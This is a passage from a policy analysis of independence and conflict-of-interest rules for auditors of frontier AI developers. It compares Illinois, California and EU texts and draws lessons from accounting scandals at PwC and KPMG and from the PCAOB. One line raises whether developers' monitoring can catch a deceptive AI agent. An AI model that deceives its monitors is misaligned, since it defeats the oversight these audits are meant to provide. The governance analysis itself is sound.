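If this rule on services applied to frontier AI, an evaluator that advised a developer on its safety framework in March could not begin auditing the framework until the following March. The rule also reduces the temptation that the accounting research found in auditors who hope for future consulting work, because they must wait at least a year for it. However, the rule covers only services "related to the matters audited", so an auditor of a developer's safety practices could still help it sell chatbots to banks, unless the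 general ban on conflicts prohibited this.

Like the limit in accounting, the ten-year limit would take years to affect AI evaluators, and Article 37 has no specific rule on auditors who leave to work for the platform.

### Standards that nobody has to follow

Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum released its first standard, AEF-1, at a launch event in San Diego that Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a gathering of organisations working in the public interest. AEF-1 covers the time and access an evaluation needs and the evaluator's independence, and the forum opposes contingent fees. Bak-Coleman raises a serious objection, that the standard tolerates close personal ties. Evaluators have an interest in a standard that most of them can already meet, and developers have no duty to hire only evaluators that adopt it.

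The open letter of September 2026 has more than 200 signatures, including that of the head of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Some of the signatories are evaluators themselves. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. They also suggest that each developer give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff, which would make it harder for one group to soften a finding unnoticed. The letter's ban on other significant business with frontier developers is stricter than anything in the Illinois, California or EU texts.

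Developers have made promises of their own. OpenAI stated in September that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing begins, and that methods and conflicts should be disclosed, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The same report says developers discussed protecting trade secrets by barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would make conflicts worse, because it could tie a large part of a small evaluator's staff to a single developer, when the safest position is to have several clients and depend on none. Keeping separate teams for separate developers would protect secrets with less damage, if the evaluator had enough people.

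No law yet requires pooled payment. SB 315, AB 1405 and SB 813 let the developer choose and pay its auditor, and none limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers, CalMatters reported.

### Bills in Massachusetts and Congress

A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic has backed it and OpenAI has backed a narrower version, according to *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. If the bill covered five developers, they would need 15 evaluations a year for Massachusetts alone. That would give evaluators more work but strain the small pool of people without conflicts of interest.

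The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have outside experts judge whether a developer's safety framework keeps catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds, according to Fortune (2026). This is harder to assess than the main issue in Illinois, which is whether the developer has a framework and follows it, and it leaves more room for a biased auditor. Honest auditors can usually agree on whether a company ran a test it had promised, but they may well disagree on how much risk is acceptable, and a reader would find it hard to tell an honest disagreement from a favour to the developer.

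The bill has supporters in both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, backs it, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote in September.

Illinois's SB 315 lets a developer follow a designated federal law instead of the state's audit requirement, provided that the federal law requires independent audits under rules at least substantially equivalent to SB 315's. Illinois officials would have to decide whether a federal law with weaker conflict-of-interest rules met that condition. If they decided it did, developers could avoid SB 315's ban on financial interests by following the federal law.

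### Are there any standards to audit against?

Business groups objected to California's registry mainly because they thought it came too early. The Business Software Alliance, which represents software companies, sent a letter of concern in 2025 saying that the industry was still developing and that audits were costly, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The California Chamber of Commerce firmly opposed the bill, AB 1405. Citizen Portal reported that the chamber's witness at a committee hearing called it "premature" because AI auditing had no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. The witness warned that a registry without clear standards would promote questionable audits and "breed distrust".

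Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for frontier AI, and accounting standards offer no guidance on whether a company's monitoring can catch a deceptive AI agent. AB 1405 requires widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". One auditor could examine a developer for two weeks and another could examine the same developer for six months, and both could claim to have complied.

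Supporters reply that demand has to come first. The chief executive of the Transparency Coalition, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told the same hearing that businesses could not function without audited accounts and that registered auditors could give AI the same public confidence. The history of accounting partly supports this argument. In 1933 Congress began to require audited accounts from companies that sold securities to the public, but American accountants didn't adopt their first set of generally accepted auditing standards until 1948. However, accounting was already a licensed profession with thousands of members in 1933, while AI auditing has a few hundred people and no licence.

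MultiState notes that the 2028 start also gives the field roughly a year and a half from the law's passage to build expertise. That is enough time to train people to run tests and to agree on what a report should contain, but probably not enough to settle how an auditor should judge a whole safety framework. According to Fortune, the federal bill would create a market for independent verification, which would attract engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers. Compulsory audits also give evaluators the steady income they need to hire.

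The cost objection is weak for frontier developers. At the $600,000 used in earlier examples, a yearly audit would cost the smallest developer covered by Illinois's law about 0.12% of its revenue. The burden would be heavier for a small company that uses AI to screen job applicants, but neither state's new law requires such a company to buy an audit.

Conflict rules also shouldn't wait for technical standards. Someone testing a monitor shouldn't own the developer's shares or have built the monitor, whatever test method they use. Rules on shares, contingent fees and self-review could apply immediately, while the methods develop. If anything, they are more urgent when methods are unsettled, because an auditor who can choose among several defensible methods can choose the one that suits the client.

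The chamber's worry about false confidence is harder to dismiss. AB 1405 requires the agency to post a prominent notice that registration is not an endorsement. But developers will still be able to advertise that a state-registered auditor checked them, and many readers will take this to mean that the state vouches for the auditor's independence.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, raises a different problem with compulsory audits. Jefferson Public Radio reports that he and his colleagues found organisations more likely to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. Bauer-Kahan believes strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. Gujarat's pollution audits fit both views, since they were always compulsory but auditors became far more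 honest only under the new rules. American laws so far resemble Gujarat's old rules more than its new ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the two California bills, though OpenAI did so only in the week Newsom signed them, according to the Axios article. AVERI, Brundage's non-profit, endorsed the Illinois bill. Their support shows that the laws are workable for developers and welcome to auditors, but each group has an interest in the outcome. A developer can more easily support an audit law that lets it pick the auditor.

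### METR and Accenture under the same rules

Anthropic's two best-known evaluators would fare quite differently under these texts, and the results show how much depends on undefined words.

METR takes no fee from Anthropic, and there is no sign that either owns any part of the other. Under SB 315, METR could probably serve as Anthropic's auditor in 2028. Its report would have to list any staff conflicts, which might give readers enough detail to assess the "strong social ties" it has admitted only in general terms. Under AB 1405, those ties could count as a relationship that impairs objectivity, at least for the people who have them. The obvious remedy would be to keep those people off the audit. If METR applied to become an IVO, its free use of Anthropic's models would raise the question of operational dependence.

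Accenture's problem is its commercial partnership with Anthropic. Accountants distinguish a financial interest, which usually means ownership or a loan, from a business relationship. If Illinois follows that usage, its ban wouldn't cover this partnership, and Accenture could audit Anthropic with only a brief disclosure. California's AB 1405 explicitly lists business relationships. An auditor that earns money when customers adopt the developer's products would struggle to explain why that shouldn't be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture might argue that Faculty works separately from the consultants who sell Claude, and the agency would have to decide whether that is enough.

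California has a stronger rule on business ties than Illinois, but only Illinois requires developers to buy an audit. A developer that wanted Accenture for its Illinois audit might still have to satisfy California's rule. Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in San Francisco, and an audit of a safety framework there could easily serve both states' laws, in which case AB 1405 would apply from 2029.

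The simplest improvement would be for Illinois and California to adopt each other's safeguards. Illinois could add California's rules on self-review, business ties and former employees, and California could require auditors, as Illinois does, to publish their conflicts and name the people who did the work. Both could also adopt Article 37's 12-month limits on other services, but they would still need a waiting period before lead auditors can join the developer they audited.

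### The rules side by side

| Text | Financial interests | Disclosure | Moves by staff | Other services | Contingent fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Bans any between developer and auditor; seems to allow staff to own shares | Published report names the team and its conflicts | No rule | No rule | Banned |
| California AB 1405 | Bans those reasonably expected to impair independence | Neither registry nor report has to show conflicts | No job talks during the audit; one year before auditing work a person was responsible for at the developer | Bans self-review; the general test covers the rest | No express ban |
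| California SB 813 | IVOs must keep them from affecting judgment | Yearly report on relevant changes in funding | Nothing beyond AB 1405 | No operational or management dependence | Banned |
| EU Code of Practice | No financial dependence on the developer | Developer justifies its choice of evaluator to the AI Office | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | General ban on conflicts | Declaration of interests in the report | No specific rule | Bans related services for 12 months before and after | Banned |

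## Who checks that auditors keep the rules?

Rules on shares, job negotiations and side contracts depend heavily on auditors reporting their own ties. Financial auditors have had to report theirs for decades, and they often leave some out. Accounting firms therefore check their own staff, the PCAOB inspects the firms, and the SEC can punish both firms and individuals. AI auditors have no inspector yet, and the new state laws would mostly rely on somebody noticing a breach and complaining.

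### Thousands of breaches at PricewaterhouseCoopers

In January 1999, the SEC (1999) censured the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) over more than 70 cases in which partners, managers or its own pension fund had bought securities of companies it audited. PwC agreed to pay $2.5 million for education on auditor independence and to conduct an internal investigation supervised by an outside lawyer, Jess Fardella.

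PwC first asked its roughly 39,000 US professionals to report any breaches of the independence rules. The investigation found more than 8,000 breaches over two and a half years. About half were related to the 1998 merger that created PwC, according to CFO. A merger can bar an auditor from holding shares they already own, because the other firm may audit the company that issued them.

The firm then checked a random sample of its staff. In *Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP*, Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues (2000) found that more than three quarters of the partners sampled had failed to report at least one breach, even though the SEC had ordered the exercise. The causes were mostly mistakes and carelessness. Some people had forgotten an investment, and others hadn't looked at the firm's list of clients or had misunderstood the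 rules. At least one person admitted breaking the rules deliberately.

The investigators didn't assess whether the breaches had affected any audits, and they came across no sign of it. Their figures don't separate large holdings from small ones. *Critical of Special Report* (2000), a letter in the Journal of Accountancy defending PwC, noted that SEC chairman Arthur Levitt had called the vast majority of the breaches minor and inadvertent. That is a reasonable defence of PwC's audits but not of self-reporting, because an account is missing from the records whether a partner forgets it or hides it.

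The SEC then offered other accounting firms a partial amnesty. Firms that reviewed and reported their past breaches were safe from enforcement, except in the most serious cases, such as a senior member of an audit team owning the client's stock, according to the SEC (2000). Illinois or California could make a similar offer to AI evaluators before compulsory audits start in 2028. Evaluators would have a reason to look for old shareholdings, and the states would learn how common they are.

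### How accounting firms are checked now

Large accounting firms make managers and partners record their investments in a database, which the firm checks against its client list. Staff also confirm at least once a year that they have followed the rules. Some firms now ask for this confirmation every three or six months, according to CPA Practice Advisor. Some also send reminders to people who have listed no investments, entered nothing for a spouse, or not opened the database for three months.

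The SEC's independence rule gives firms a reason to run such systems. If an employee unknowingly breaks the rule, the firm can remain independent only if it already had adequate controls and corrects the problem promptly.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron's collapse, conducts yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. Its inspectors review a selection of audits and test how the firm monitors its staff's independence. If they still see a potential problem after discussing it with the firm, they issue a written comment.

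The PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Independence* (2024) reports that independence accounted for 7% of inspectors' comments in 2021, 9% in 2022 and 14% in 2023. The increase doesn't prove that auditors were getting worse, because inspectors were bound to find more problems in 2023, when they began checking certain independence requirements at every firm they inspected and on every audit they reviewed.

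Many of the problems involved paperwork. In 2023, 34% of the independence comments were about services for which the firm couldn't show advance approval from the client's audit committee. Another 31% were about confirmations of independence, and only 9% were about forbidden financial relationships.

More worryingly, some firms that tested their own staff found that a high proportion of managers, directors and partners hadn't reported all the investments they were supposed to, even though they certify every year that they comply. The PCAOB doesn't give the figure, and an unreported investment isn't necessarily a forbidden one. But 25 years after the PwC investigation, a signed confirmation is still weak evidence that someone has disclosed everything.

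The SEC can also take firms to court. In 2024 the accounting firm Prager Metis agreed to pay $1 million in penalties, plus about $205,000 in repaid earnings and interest, over clauses in more than 200 engagements that required clients to cover some of the firm's losses. An AI evaluator that fears a lawsuit might want the same promise from a developer, and the Illinois and California laws don't specifically prohibit it.

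### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB still has full power to register accounting firms, set auditing standards, inspect audits and discipline auditors. It can fine firms and individuals, and bar them from auditing listed companies. But its political position is weak. In 2025 it survived an attempt in Congress to abolish it, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025).

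The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. Umesh (2026) reports in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that in November the board approved $350 million for 2027, which the SEC still has to approve. Cohn (2026) reports in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August the board was also planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

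The board's inspectors will also shift their focus to firms' quality control systems, using reviews of individual audits as a supplement. Umesh reports that its enforcement staff will focus on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) described a somewhat broader focus that included significant risks to the integrity of audits.

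A regulator of AI auditors shouldn't copy the narrower test. Nobody showed that the breaches at PwC had damaged any audit, so a regulator that waited for proof of damage would have ignored nearly all of them. In frontier AI, damage from a biased audit would be even harder to prove, and it might be a disaster that the audit should have helped to prevent.

### How KPMG got the inspection lists

PCAOB inspections work partly because firms don't know in advance which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2015 the accounting firm KPMG, which had been doing badly in inspections, hired a PCAOB official who brought confidential documents with him, including the list of KPMG audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. He shared the list with senior people at the firm.

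KPMG got later lists through another former PCAOB employee, whose source still worked at the PCAOB and hoped for a job at KPMG. Once the firm knew which audits the inspectors had chosen, its staff reviewed and improved the files for those audits, after KPMG had already issued its audit reports. The scheme ended in 2017, when a KPMG partner reported it after being told that her audit was on the list.

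KPMG dismissed several of the people involved and in 2019 paid $50 million to settle with the SEC. The settlement also covered cheating by staff on internal training exams. Courts later threw out the criminal convictions because the fraud laws prosecutors used didn't cover this kind of confidential information.

An overseer therefore needs cooling-off rules for its own staff. If the official had had to wait a year before joining KPMG, the 2015 list would have been useless by the time he arrived. But a waiting period wouldn't have stopped the source who was still at the PCAOB. To stop that leak, the PCAOB would have needed to make staff report talks with prospective employers, limit more tightly who could see the list, and choose audits later so that there was less time to leak it.

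Similar leaks could undermine the surprise checks that AI auditing needs. If a second team repeats a random fifth of an evaluator's tests, neither the evaluator nor the developer can know in advance which fifth. But the people who choose the tests would come from a field in which nearly everyone has worked with, or might want to work for, one of the organisations they are checking.

### California waits for a complaint

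Under AB 1405, anyone can report misconduct by a registered AI auditor through a state website. The Government Operations Agency may then investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. A violation is grounds for the agency to remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general, according to the bill text on CalMatters. The agency must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

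Removal from the registry will be a serious penalty from 2029, when unregistered auditors may no longer do covered audits. AB 1405 gives the agency until January 1, 2029, to open the registry, but Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 moved that deadline up to December 1, 2027. An auditor removed between those dates could keep doing covered audits until the ban begins. The law sets no fines of its own. If the agency finds that a licensed accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

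In the state's voluntary tier, the agency can also suspend or end an IVO's designation. It must write procedures for doing so that take account of conflicts of interest and of false statements in applications, audit reports or disclosures, according to SB 813's text in CalMatters. An auditor that lost its designation could still work as an ordinary registered auditor unless the agency also removed it from the registry.

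California's best safeguard is its protection for the auditor's own employees. A registered auditor may not stop them from reporting a suspected violation to the state or retaliate if they do. In the KPMG case, an insider exposed the scheme, not an inspection. But employees can only report what they know, and few know what investments their colleagues hold.

### Illinois fines the developer

Illinois relies on the developer to make sure its auditor keeps the rules. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's text in May, a developer that fails to have an independent audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Only the attorney general can sue. The section on penalties doesn't mention auditors, so it sets no penalty for an auditor that lies about its conflicts.

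This gives a developer only a weak reason to ask about its auditor's shareholdings. Every developer covered has revenue of more than $500 million, so the maximum first penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. It's also unclear whether the state could penalise a developer that didn't know about an auditor's secret holding. The whistleblower section protects certain employees of the developer, but not the auditor's staff.

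The ownership list that privately held developers must file won't help with individual auditors either, because it covers only owners of 5% or more. A former employee with $4 million in OpenAI shares would own about 0.0005% of the company.

Neither state requires auditors to check their employees' brokerage statements or provides for routine inspections of auditors. Both would therefore probably miss an undisclosed shareholding, an informal promise of a job, or a finding softened to please the developer. California could fix part of this without a new law because the agency may adopt further standards on independence. The agency could require registered auditors to check the holdings of everyone on an audit each year and keep the evidence.

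### A PCAOB for AI auditors?

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB. The government would give final approval to its standards, and the body could punish a bad auditor by revoking its accreditation. They hope it could also adapt as quickly as a private company.

California came close to creating something similar. An earlier version of SB 813 included a commission that would also have written procedures for suspending auditors, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators dropped the commission, and the final law gave that work to an existing agency.

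**Funding** could come from compulsory fees, as it does for the PCAOB. The PCAOB's support fee for 2026 totals $306.0 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and securities brokers and dealers pay the rest, according to the SEC (2026). Illinois's bill has a small version of this arrangement, requiring each large frontier developer to pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law.

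A fee on AI developers would come from far fewer companies. If five developers split the budget equally, a lawsuit by one of them over the fee could hold up a fifth of the money. The law should therefore fix the fee for several years and let the body build up a reserve. This would also help protect the body from politicians, who can weaken an inspector by cutting its budget.

**Staffing** is harder. If the body had $8 million a year and, like the PCAOB, spent about 75% of it on personnel, it could employ 20 people at $300,000 each. If all of them were experts on frontier models, the body would have at least two fifths as many staff as METR, and the audits themselves might suffer.

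Many of the checks don't require knowledge of AI. An accountant or a lawyer can compare brokerage statements with a list of developers, check contracts for hidden services, and ask when job talks began. Only the reviews of technical work need AI experts, and the oversight body could borrow a few at a time from universities or from evaluators that haven't audited the developer in question.

**Freedom from the developers** would need strict rules for the body's own people. None of them should own shares in any frontier developer, and technical staff should wait at least a year before joining a developer or evaluator they have inspected. By law, only two of the PCAOB's five board members may be, or have been, certified public accountants, and a chair who is one must have been out of practice for at least five years. An AI body could set similar limits on former employees of developers and evaluators.

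### The case against

The most practical objection is cost. California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on an earlier version of AB 1405, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Five audits a year at $600,000 each, the price used in earlier examples, would cost $3 million, so the state could spend two or three times as much on overseeing the auditors as developers spend on the audits. The PCAOB can spread its costs over many more audits. In 2024 it expected to inspect about 930, according to its *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*.

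Capture is the other main objection. The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the largest firms the board inspects, before retiring in 2019, according to the SEC (2026). That doesn't show he favours the firms, and someone who had never worked on an audit would struggle to oversee audits. But an AI body would have far fewer people to choose from. Its experts might have to judge the work of former housemates, and a few developers would have strong reasons to influence every appointment.

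There is also little reason to expect such a body to act quickly. The PCAOB adopted a new standard for firms' quality control in May 2024, to take effect in December 2025. It then delayed the standard, and in 2026 its chairman told staff to seek more comments on it, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). Frontier developers can release several generations of models in that time.

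It makes sense to start small, because a full equivalent of the PCAOB for a handful of AI auditors would be expensive and would have few agreed technical standards to enforce. An office of three or four investigators who checked only conflicts of interest could begin much sooner. AI auditors could also pay an outside accounting firm to check their staff's financial holdings and publish the results, but the firm would be less independent than a public inspector because the auditor could dismiss it.

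### Would a hidden shareholding come to light?

*This example is hypothetical.* A tester at a 40-person evaluator helps audit Developer A. Her husband has $200,000 of Developer A's shares in his brokerage account, and she tells nobody.

| System | What might reveal the shares | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly confirmation alone | Her own answer | They stay hidden |
| Large accounting firm's tracking | A test of the couple's brokerage statements | The firm finds them if it tests her |
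| PCAOB inspection | Weak tracking by her firm | Inspectors criticise the system but may never see the account |
| California's AB 1405 | A complaint from someone who knows | They stay hidden unless someone reports her |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The list of conflicts in the audit report | They stay hidden, since the list relies on her answer |
| AI inspector with access to statements | A check of everyone on the audit | The inspector finds them, unless she conceals the account |

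If the evaluator tested a random fifth of its staff each year, it would have about a 49% chance of finding the shares within three years. A firm as large as PwC may be unable to test more than that, but an evaluator with 40 staff could test everyone in 120 hours a year, at three hours a person.

If Developer A is privately held, there is an even easier check. A private company normally keeps a record of all its shareholders, so the inspector could compare that record with the names of the audit team and their spouses. This would work for OpenAI today, but less well for Anthropic or Google, because brokers usually hold listed shares for customers whose names the company may not know.

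Routine checks will not find an account that the couple leave out. The inspector could ask for their tax returns, which normally show dividends and sales, but shares that pay no dividend may not appear until the couple sell them. But the tester would have signed a false statement. Her employer could dismiss her for it, and a regulator with the PCAOB's powers could bar her from future audits.
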